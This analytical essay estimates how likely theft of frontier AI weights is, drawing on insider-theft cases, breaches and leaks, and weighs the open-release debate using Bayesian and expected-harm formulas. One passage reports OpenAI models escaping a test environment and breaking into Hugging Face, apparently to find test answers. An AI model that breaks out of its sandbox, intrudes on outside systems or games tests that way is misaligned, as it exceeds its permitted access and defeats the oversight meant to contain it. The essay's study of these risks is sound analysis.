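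Google logged file transfers from its network, so it had a record of the copying from the start, but it did not act on that record for a year and a half. In early December 2023 it noticed a new upload, which Ding had made while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only around 29 December, when it searched his network history after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of another company. The case became public on 6 March 2024, when prosecutors announced four charges of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).

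Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of all 14. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described this as the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

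The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

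The acquittal matters more for forecasts than the short sentence. Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the ruling doesn't establish that the government had no interest in the files. But the best-documented theft of AI secrets from a leading developer now looks like an employee stealing for his own business, so it is no longer good evidence for a rate of state infiltration such as Dean's 0.5%.

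xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, noticed its loss much faster. Xuechen Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to all of its technology. PPC Land, a marketing news site, summarises the company's complaint: Li copied confidential files to a personal storage system on 25 July 2025, resigned three days later, and had already accepted a job at OpenAI. A routine security review turned up the copying on 11 August. xAI says that Li admitted it in a handwritten statement a few days later, with his lawyer present. It sued him on 28 August.

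xAI had helped Li sell about $7 million of its shares that summer, partly to keep him at the company, and he allegedly copied the files on the day he received the last payment.

On 2 September the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its information was deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that xAI accused him of taking its "entire code base", and that his lawyer was worried about self-incrimination in a possible criminal case. OpenAI later withdrew its job offer to Li, according to Courthouse News.

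xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had encouraged the theft. The law firm Beck Reed Riden notes that xAI's list of stolen secrets included the full source code and architecture of its Grok model. Source code is the set of programs that build and run a model. A thief who has the code but not the weights still has to pay for training.

According to the Daily Journal, Judge Rita Lin wrote that Li and a colleague had moved source code onto their own devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told them to. Lin was deciding whether the suit could go ahead. Judges generally accept the plaintiff's version of the facts at that stage, so she did not find that the two engineers had moved the code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she dismissed the suit for good in June 2026.

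Ding and Li were both preparing for other jobs in which the files would have been useful. An engineer who joins or starts a rival company gains more from designs and code than from a finished model that nobody could sell openly. A government spy might well prefer the weights. The two cases therefore provide much evidence about whether trusted employees will steal, but little about whether they could steal weights, because neither man is known to have tried.

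The files Ding uploaded were also far smaller than a frontier model's weights, so limits on outgoing data that would have allowed his uploads might still have blocked an upload of the weights.

### Outsiders who got in

In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

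This case is the most useful one for estimating how often companies disclose breaches they know about. An outsider had broken in, the company knew about it, and no court case or angry customer forced the company to disclose it. The company stayed silent for at least 15 months, until people who knew about the intrusion talked to a newspaper. A theft of weights would be far more serious than a theft of forum posts, so silence would be harder to justify. But it would also be far more embarrassing, and a government trying to trace the thief might ask the company not to announce it.

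The group that got into Claude Mythos Preview made much less effort to hide. Its members, who knew each other from a private online forum, started using the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, says they got in through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. They used the model regularly, though not for hacking. Bloomberg saw a live demonstration, and the group apparently still had access when the reporters were checking the story.

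Anthropic said that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that it had not discovered the group itself. According to The Next Web, it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems. Even so, the two weeks are a reason to doubt that detection would be quick. Anthropic considered this model too dangerous for general release, and the group's requests, unlike requests to a stolen copy, all went to a copy that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

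The OpenAI break-in reported in September 2026 began on 23 July. Using Claude, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and eventually reached the company's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them and paid a $6,500 reward.

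Weights are usually too large to store alongside code, so access to the code doesn't by itself give access to the weights. But code can help an attacker by revealing where a company stores its models and which programs can read them. The incident shows that a small team could get far into OpenAI's systems in the summer of 2026, which fits the poor rating that reviewers gave the company. The researchers reported their own intrusion, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have detected it. A criminal gang or an intelligence service that found the same flaws would have kept them secret.

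On the weekend of 11 July, less than two weeks before the Hacktron test began, OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards to run about 900 tests of whether an AI can turn a known software bug into a working attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and one that it had not yet released.

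According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in an August technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The models had also got into other companies' systems.

Nobody has shown that these models copied any weights, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm that they did by the end of the year. One of Hugging Face's founders said that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. OpenAI overlooked unusual activity on its own machines for weeks, which is more relevant to weight theft. The systems that watch a test environment may differ from those that guard the weights, so this is only partial evidence that weight theft would go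 unnoticed. But an intelligence service would try much harder to avoid attention than models that were searching for test answers.

### Weights that leaked after limited sharing

The two known leaks of complete models happened differently from all of these incidents. In late February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

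In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mensch added that the copy contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a file to the customer who received it.

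Neither leaker had to break into a developer's servers, because the developers had already sent the files out. The leaks are therefore strong evidence that weights will leak if enough people hold copies, but weak evidence about companies that don't share the files. They also became public immediately, because the leakers wanted to publish the files. A record of incidents will include nearly every leak of this kind, but may include very few thefts by people who wanted to use a model secretly.

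### Finding a theft and admitting it

The delays in the table combine the time a company took to discover an incident and the time it then took for the incident to become public. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's uploads, and the public heard about them a little over two months later. xAI took 17 days to discover what Li had allegedly done and another 17 to sue. After the forum intrusion, the company knew about it but stayed silent for 15 months.

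The difference is probably due to prosecutions and lawsuits, which produce public documents. Google and xAI each had a named former employee within reach of American law. The FBI searched Ding's home within ten days of Google's discovery, and xAI had to go to court to stop Li from using its files at OpenAI. A company whose weights are stolen by hackers in another country has nobody to sue. American prosecutors sometimes charge foreign hackers in their absence, but they first have to identify them.

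Someone other than the developer exposed most of the remaining incidents. Bloomberg reported on the Mythos group, and Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI explained it. If a state quietly copied a file from a developer's own servers, there would be no second victim to report the theft, and the state's staff would be much less likely to show a journalist what they had done.

Securities rules and press leaks are also reasons to expect more disclosure than this. Since late 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges, including Google and Meta, have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A theft of frontier weights would surely qualify, but the US attorney general can allow a delay on grounds of national security, and a theft by a foreign state is an obvious case for one. Leaks may lead to more disclosure than the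 rule does. The OpenAI forum intrusion eventually became public, and once a company discovered that a model had been stolen, dozens of people there and in the government would probably know.

### What the absence of a confirmed theft proves

How much silence should reassure a forecaster depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Let *p* be the belief, before considering the silence, that at least one theft has happened. Let *c* be the chance that such a theft, if it happened, would have been confirmed by now. After hearing of no confirmed theft, the belief should be:

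p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The top line is the chance that a theft happened and stayed secret. The bottom line adds the chance that no theft happened, which would also leave nothing to confirm.

| Belief before considering the silence | 20% chance of confirmation | 50% chance of confirmation | 80% chance of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 44% |

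Somebody who starts at 50% should drop to 17% if thefts usually come out, but only to 44% if they usually don't. People who find the clean record comforting and people who ignore it disagree largely about *c*, the probability that a theft comes out.

The cases at first seem to favour the higher figure. Apart from the forum intrusion and Ding's uploads, every incident in the table became public within about two months of the first known act. If weight thefts became public as quickly, nearly all of them would be public by now.

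But the table lists only incidents that became public, so it can't show what share of all incidents did. It omits thefts that nobody has discovered and thefts that a company discovered but kept quiet about. This partly explains the short delays, since an incident from the summer of 2026 could be on the list only if it came to light within a few months. If thefts were spread evenly over the past three years and each took 21 months to become public, as Ding's did, only those from the first 15 months, or 42% of the total, would be known today, even though all of them would come out eventually. With Li's delay of five weeks, 97% would be known.

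Clumsy thieves are also overrepresented in the list. Suppose there are as many skilled thieves as clumsy ones, and that companies catch 90% of the clumsy and 10% of the skilled. Nine in ten known thieves would then be clumsy, and the typical known case would be a poor guide to the typical theft. Chhabria described Ding's conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took 19 months to catch him, and did so only after he had introduced himself to investors as another company's chief executive. Google may have improved its monitoring since then, and xAI's review two years later was much faster, but a trained agent with no company to promote could reasonably expect to go undetected for longer than Ding did.

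For a theft by a state, a chance of confirmation near 20% therefore seems much more plausible than one near 80%. If developers or governments have discovered 40% of such thefts by now, and 60% of those discoveries have become public, the chance of confirmation is 24%. The absence of a confirmed theft would then lower a 50% belief that one has happened to 43%. Both inputs are guesses. The 40% is slightly below the probability Dean's forecasters gave that the US government would discover a theft within a month, because their question was about 2027, when they might expect the government to be watching more closely. The 60% takes into account both the silence about the forum breach and its eventual disclosure.

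The higher figure is more realistic for other thieves. A criminal gang would have to offer the model for sale or demand a ransom, and an activist would publish it. A departing employee might stay hidden, but would face the kind of review and lawsuit that Li faced. The absence of public reports is decent evidence that none of them has taken a leading developer's weights.

When states and other thieves are considered separately, a lack of confirmed thefts can leave the probability of theft by a state almost unchanged. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 35% probability that a state has copied a model, 15% that only some other thief has, and 50% that nobody has. If thefts by states have a 20% chance of being confirmed and thefts by others have an 80% chance, the lack of confirmation raises the probability that nobody has stolen a model to 62% and lowers the probability that only some other thief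 has to 4%. The probability of theft by a state stays at about 35%, because the lack of confirmation is much stronger evidence against theft by others.

Silence is also stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If a state had copied ten models, and each theft had an independent 20% chance of being confirmed, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be only 11%. A 50% belief in ten such thefts should then fall to about 10%. But the thefts probably would not be independent. If the state used the same route each time, the ten thefts might all be exposed together or all stay secret. In that extreme case, the belief would fall only to 44%, the same as for a single theft.

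These reductions don't apply to an estimate that already accounts for the lack of confirmed thefts. Ladish knew in February 2024 that nobody had confirmed a theft, so he would have had to lower his estimate only for the lack of confirmations since then. A forecaster who settles on 50% in December 2026, knowing that no theft has been confirmed, should leave it at 50%.

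## Whether likely theft weakens the case against open release

Some supporters of open release think developers achieve very little by keeping frontier weights private if a state can probably steal them and may already have done so. In their view, the most dangerous adversaries will get the model anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps it from everyone else.

### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

The best-known version of this argument is *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 23 July 2024, the day the company released Llama 3.1. Some people wanted American developers to close their models to keep them from China. Zuckerberg replied that this would not work, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and most technology companies do little to make it harder. He wrote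 that a world of closed models would probably leave the best AI with a few big companies and hostile states, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out.

Zuckerberg's remark about thumb drives was accurate, since the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on a one-terabyte drive. But only an insider who can plug a drive into the right machine could steal it that way. He gave no probability of theft and no estimate of how long one would take. His conclusion holds only if theft is both very likely and fast, because keeping the weights private still disadvantages a state that has only an even chance of copying a model or needs a year to do it.

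Meta also had less to lose from publishing model weights than its rivals did. Zuckerberg said in the same letter that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta offered its later Muse Spark models only through its own products and programming interface. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company released the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 and said it planned to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well.

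The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he promised that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models and gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. He wrote that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", but he did not repeat the argument about espionage.

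That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter. If two months matter so much, forcing China to spend several months stealing a model is worth something too. Zuckerberg could answer that much of the American lead lies in chips, which a thief doesn't get with the weights, and he supports export controls on chips. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed for a while doesn't show that he changed his mind about theft, since a company can have commercial reasons for closing a model even if it expects spies to copy it.

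### From "stolen anyway" to "available anyway"

Theft plays a much smaller part in the 2026 dispute. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter against restricting open models. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent the US from banning or limiting open models.

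The signers come closest to the theft argument when they write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They don't estimate how likely a breach is or say that it would involve the weights. They also conclude only that society should not rely on a handful of closed models, which is a milder conclusion than Zuckerberg's. OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed, so they evidently don't think the risk of theft makes secrecy pointless.

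A more common argument now is that dangerous people will get capable AI whatever American developers do, because Chinese companies give it away. Scott Alexander summed it up in Astral Codex Ten as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point to Scientific American in September. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Stoica doubts restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

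This version is much easier to check, since anyone can see which models are available for download. But it only supports releasing models that are no more capable than the best open ones. A developer that wants to release a model several months ahead of those can't argue that everyone has something similar, though it can argue that the adversaries who matter will steal the model. The likelihood of theft is therefore still relevant to frontier models, whose release would have the largest effect.

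### One thief or everyone

The obvious reply to Zuckerberg is that open release gives a model to everyone, not just to the one actor that would have stolen it. If Chinese intelligence steals a model, a fraudster in another country gains nothing.

A release also provides more than the file, because many people adapt a published model at once and can use each other's work. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that hundreds of "abliterated" versions, which have their trained-in refusals removed, appeared after OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in 2025. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger lies in the software built around a model to let it act by itself. Most criminals benefit when others build such software and remove refusals for them, whereas a spy agency can do both itself.

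How much likely theft weakens the case against open release depends on the threat in question. For someone worried mainly about China's army and intelligence services, a Chinese theft would do much of the damage of a release, though it would not give the weights to Russia, Iran or North Korea. Likely theft weakens the case less for someone worried about engineered diseases, because that danger grows with the number of people who can use a model without safeguards, and one secret copy in a government data centre hardly changes that number.

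The reply also depends on the thief keeping the copy private. A state has good reasons to do so, because publishing the model would reveal the theft, help the victim find the security weakness and give the same capabilities to the state's own enemies. An activist would publish it, and the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu posted them straight away.

Even a state might fail to keep its copy secret. The US National Security Agency reportedly used EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. Within a month, the WannaCry attack had used it to lock computers in about 150 countries. Model weights would be harder to smuggle out of a spy agency than a small program, but they would stay useful for longer because no software update can disable a stolen model. The possibility of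 a second leak is a reason to count some of the harm of a release as part of the harm of a theft, but not all of it, because the second leak may never happen, or may happen only when the model is old.

### What a delay is worth

Theft usually takes time. RAND allows a year for a standard operation by a leading state, while a released model is available to everyone immediately. Alexander argues that when closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, developers can warn the public and prepare for what open models will soon be able to do. If a state secretly stole a closed model, criminals would still have to wait for an open one.

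For the state itself, the delay may be much shorter than RAND's figure. A state that already has a spy on the staff or access to the developer's network could copy a model soon after training finishes, perhaps months before the developer would have been ready to release it openly. It could also take models the developer never intended to offer to anyone.

### Three conclusions from one premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner started from almost the same premise as Zuckerberg but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Situational Awareness*, published the month before Zuckerberg's letter, he accused the leading labs of handing their secrets to China "on a silver platter" and wanted them to secure those secrets instead. Developers can improve poor security, so it is odd to treat it as fixed when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

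Keeping the weights private also lets a developer publish them later, but a release cannot be undone, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) stresses. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

Supporters of open release can reply that better security will come too late, as Thiergart feared. A model finished next spring will have roughly the security that the December reviews described. That objection is fair for theft attempts by states, but existing defences already give considerable protection against weaker thieves, and open release would remove it. The theft argument can also become partly self-fulfilling, because a company that expects to publish its weights has less reason to pay for guarding them.

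A third conclusion is that developers should not build a model too dangerous to publish until they can protect it. In the AI Safety Newsletter, the Center for AI Safety argued after the Hugging Face attack that strengthening computer security enough to contain AI would probably take years, and that capabilities would advance faster than security unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The Center was writing about models that escape, but the same mismatch exists for models that people steal. Anyone who thinks that theft is nearly certain and that a stolen model could cause a catastrophe should find this conclusion more natural than Zuckerberg's.

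### Defenders without the model

Theft gives supporters of openness another argument, which is hard to dismiss. A state that stole a model would have an unrestricted copy, while the people defending against that state would have only the restricted version. Hugging Face met a similar problem in July, when closed American models refused to analyse some of its attackers' code and its staff used a Chinese open model instead.

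Developers can reduce this disadvantage without publishing anything, as Anthropic did when it gave the makers of Firefox early access to Mythos. But they have to choose in advance which defenders get access, and they are unlikely to choose a small company or a foreign hospital. Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the US government partly trained versions of new models so that it can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems early. If that meant handing over the weights, thieves could also steal them from the government.

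Giving defenders better access to a model doesn't remove every danger. The Center for AI Safety points out that an advanced model could help develop a vaccine against an engineered disease, but many people would die before it was ready. The argument that open release helps defenders is therefore stronger for hacking, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, than for biological weapons.

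### The marginal-risk standard

All of these disagreements concern what would happen without the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this comparison explicit. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk to society compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or another relevant baseline. An analysis of a particular kind of misuse should go through six steps:

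1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary examples, from early 2024, they found a low marginal risk from open models that search for software flaws, partly because similar tools already existed and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable marginal risk from open models that make fake sexual images of real people. The finding on software flaws is badly dated, since models have become far better at hacking.

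Kapoor and colleagues do not include the theft of closed weights in their baseline. They warn against assuming that closed models are safe, but the weaknesses they name are jailbreaks and harmful retraining through the developer's own service. They mention the LLaMA leak, which shows how hard it is to enforce limits on who may download a model. Their framework can still include theft, because they explicitly allow hypothetical baselines.

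How much likely theft weakens the case against open release depends on who would misuse the model. The people who make fake sexual images are mostly individuals and small online groups, who would not receive a copy stolen by an intelligence service, so theft by a state should leave the marginal risk of releasing an image model almost unchanged. Those who search for software flaws range from lone hackers to state agencies. Likely theft raises the existing risk from the agencies, and so lowers the risk a release adds, but it changes little for lone hackers, a difference that a single figure for the marginal risk of cyberattacks would hide.

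US policy uses a similar standard. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) defined marginal risks as those unique to open models, relative to closed models and other existing technologies. The definition does not mention theft of closed models. NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how long open models take to match closed ones.

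In its discussion of public safety, NTIA also said that the protections available to closed models "might end up providing significant additional protection". The more likely theft is, the less those protections help against actors capable of it, though they remain fully effective against everyone else unless the thief passes the model on.

### A baseline that nobody can check

When developers judge a release against the models that already exist, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models. Transformer calls this baseline "a moving target". Once gpt-oss was public, the next developer could include it in the comparison for its own model.

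If the baseline for judging an open release includes stolen copies, a developer could justify almost any release by saying that China surely has the model already. Nobody outside the spy agency holding a secret copy can test it or confirm that it exists, whereas other developers can test a published model. The baseline should therefore include theft only as a probability, and only for the actors likely to end up with a copy.

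*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a standard that depends less on such guesses. Under its tiered approach, how openly developers released a model would depend on how safe they had shown it to be, taking context into account. A developer could not meet this standard simply by pointing to a possible theft.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to test all models above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. He said in July that he would not support a ban on open models. If the tests covered each model with its safeguards removed, they would show what the public could do with a released model and what a spy could do with a stolen one. A closed model that did badly would then need much better protection, which is easy to miss when comparing open and closed models.

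### Who assumes what about theft

| Who | Assumption about theft or leaks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Relatively easy for hostile states | Closing models will not keep them from China |
| Signers of the July 2026 letter | Closed models "can be breached" | Society should not rely only on closed models |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Almost certain without much better security | Lock down the labs |
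| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Leaks will be "frequent" | Be cautious about irreversible releases |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No frontier developer can reliably stop states | Improve security and limit access to the most dangerous models |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Theft of closed weights not considered | Compare open models with a realistic alternative |

None of them relies on a numerical forecast. Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner would probably give similar probabilities of Chinese theft, so a better forecast would not settle their disagreement. They disagree about whether security can improve in time and how much it matters that other people lack the model.

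Seger and colleagues expect frequent leaks but still treat withholding weights as a meaningful precaution. Their remark about leaks comes in a footnote on models whose code is public but whose weights are not, such as LLaMA. They reasoned that weight files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and easy to share without a trace. Kimi K3's is about six times that size. The remark is a good reason to doubt that a developer can keep weights from spreading after sending them to selected researchers, but it is much weaker evidence that weights will be stolen from a company that never lets the file leave its servers.

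Anthropic's position is consistent when it comes to criminals and terrorists. It can admit that a determined state would succeed in stealing a model's weights and still think that withholding them keeps the model from thousands of less capable people. That admission is harder to reconcile with its hopes for competition with China. Anthropic thinks the US could gain a lead of one to two years, but if China stole each new American model, the models it could use would lag by far less than that. The US lead would then consist mostly of chips and the ability to build the next model.

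People who favour open release can make the opposite mistake of arguing that Chinese spies make secrecy useless, then assuming that closed weights are safe when they compare the downsides of the two policies. One danger of keeping models closed when theft is frequent is that a hostile state could have a model without safeguards and nobody else would know. Publishing the weights would end that state's exclusive access, but it would also give everyone else a model without safeguards.

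## How to put a theft probability into the calculation

A short formula gives the harm that a release adds once theft is taken into account:

added harm = H(open) − [p × H(stolen) + (1 − p) × H(closed)]

- H(open) is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights.
- H(closed) is the expected harm if the developer keeps them private and nobody steals them.
- H(stolen) is the expected harm if the developer keeps them private and a particular actor, such as one state's intelligence service, steals them.
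- p is the probability of that theft, given that the developer keeps the weights private.

The square brackets contain the expected harm without a release. If p is zero, the formula compares an open model with a closed one. If p is 100%, it compares an open model with one that the thief already has.

The three harms can be in dollars, deaths or any other unit, as long as all three use the same one. Nobody has good estimates of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. The inputs below are therefore illustrative and show only how the formula behaves. The formula also leaves out the benefits of a release, so it cannot settle release decisions. Kapoor and colleagues say the same of their own framework.

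### One state or everyone

Suppose a model does no harm if it stays closed, 10 units of harm if one state holds a copy, and 100 if the developer publishes it.

| | Closed | One state has a copy | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by that state | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm caused by everyone else | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 0 | 10 | 100 |

With no chance of theft, a release adds 100 units. A 50% chance of theft lowers this to 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 95, and even certain theft lowers it only to 90. For somebody who cares only about that state's access, only the top row counts, so a release adds 10 units with no chance of theft and 5 with a 50% chance.

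The result depends on the thief's share of the harm that a release would add, which is s = (H(stolen) − H(closed)) / (H(open) − H(closed)). The possibility of theft reduces the added harm by p × s:

| Thief's share, s | 10% chance of theft | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% less | 5% less | 9% less |
| 50% | 5% less | 25% less | 45% less |
| 100% | 10% less | 50% less | 90% less |

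A single state's share is probably small for many threats. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible users into four tiers, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. A release reaches all four tiers at once. Misuse can also be cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

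Tse and colleagues, however, think misuse of the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and skill. If everyone else caused 30 units of harm instead of 90, the state's share would be 25%, and a 50% chance of theft would lower the added harm from 40 to 35.

The thief might also lose control of its copy or publish it. If a stolen copy becomes public 10% of the time, H(stolen) rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and the answer for a 50% chance of theft falls from 95 to 90.5. If it becomes public half the time, the answer is 72.5. The 10% figure seems more realistic for a state, which has good reasons to keep its copy secret. An activist would steal a model to publish it, so H(stolen) would be close to H(open).

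H(closed) is not really zero either, because customers can misuse a closed model by getting past its safeguards. If they cause 20 units of harm whether or not a state steals the weights, H(closed) is 20 and H(stolen) is 30. With H(open) still at 100, a release adds 80 units of harm if there is no chance of theft and 75 if there is a 50% chance. Counting customer misuse lowers the added harm by 20 units, four times as much as counting the chance of theft.

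A release can reduce harm if it helps defenders enough. Suppose that publishing the model lets a state's victims fix their software, which cuts the harm that state causes from 10 units to 4. Counting only that state, a release adds 4 − 10p, which is negative if the chance of theft is above 40%. This is the best case for the argument that theft favours openness. But if everyone else still causes 90 units of harm with the open model, a release adds 89 units at a 50% chance of theft. For the release to reduce total harm, defenders would have to prevent most of those 90 units as well.

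### Adding time

The formula so far treats a stolen model as if the state had it from the first day. But the theft may happen months later, and the state lacks the model until then.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare survival times in a trial that ends before all the patients have died. *Restricted mean survival time* defines a measure for this: the average time before an event, counting only the time up to a chosen cut-off. It equals the area, up to the cut-off, under the curve of the probability that the event has not happened yet. For weight theft, the event is the theft and the cut-off is the horizon T, the period over which a release makes a difference.

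Let λ be the theft intensity, so that the chance of theft in any very short period is λ times its length. If λ is constant, the chance that the state still lacks the model after t years is e^(−λt). The area under that curve up to T is:

expected time without the model = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

An intensity of 0.5 a year is the same as a 39% annual chance of theft. Over a two-year horizon, the state lacks the model for 1.26 years on average. Over a six-month horizon, it lacks the model for 0.44 years on average, which is most of the period. A release would give the state the model for the whole horizon, so it would add 1.26 years of access in the first case and 0.44 years in the second.

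At this intensity, the chance of theft within two years is 63%, but the state has the stolen copy for an average of only 0.74 years, or 37% of the period. If harm builds up steadily while the state has the model, putting 63% into the original formula would greatly exaggerate how much theft reduces the effect of a release.

The table gives the average number of months without the model for different horizons and intensities:

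| Horizon | λ = 0.1 a year | λ = 0.5 a year | λ = 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 5.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 months | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| 24 months | 21.8 | 15.2 | 5.9 |

An intensity of 2 means that a theft takes six months on average, which is faster than most of the forecasts imply. Even at that rate, a state would on average lack the model for more than half of a six-month horizon.

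*Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* gives the general version, in which the intensity can change over time. If a state needs four months to prepare and then faces an intensity of 0.5, it lacks the model for an average of 0.49 years of a half-year horizon. But a state with a spy in the company might copy the model on the first day. If there is a 30% chance of that, and the intensity is otherwise 0.5 from the start, the average falls from 0.44 years to 0.31. Existing access can therefore matter more than the intensity over a short horizon.

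The timing of the harm also matters, because attackers may do most of their damage in the first weeks after a release, before defenders fix the flaws that the model can find. At an intensity of 0.5, the chance that the state already has a stolen copy averages about 2% over the first month, so theft offsets only about 2% of the harm that the release would let the state do in that month.

### Where the horizon should end

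The horizon should end when an equally capable open model would appear anyway. After that, anyone can download such a model, whether this developer published its weights, a state stole them, or neither happened, so harm from later use is the same in every case and cancels out. Harm from earlier use still counts, even if it lasts for years.

Too long a horizon makes theft look more important than it is. At an intensity of 0.5 per year, the chance of theft is 22% within half a year and 63% within two years. But if an equally capable open model appears after six months, a theft in month 20 does not reduce the effect of a release.

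Measurements of the gap between open and closed models suggest a horizon of roughly four to ten months:

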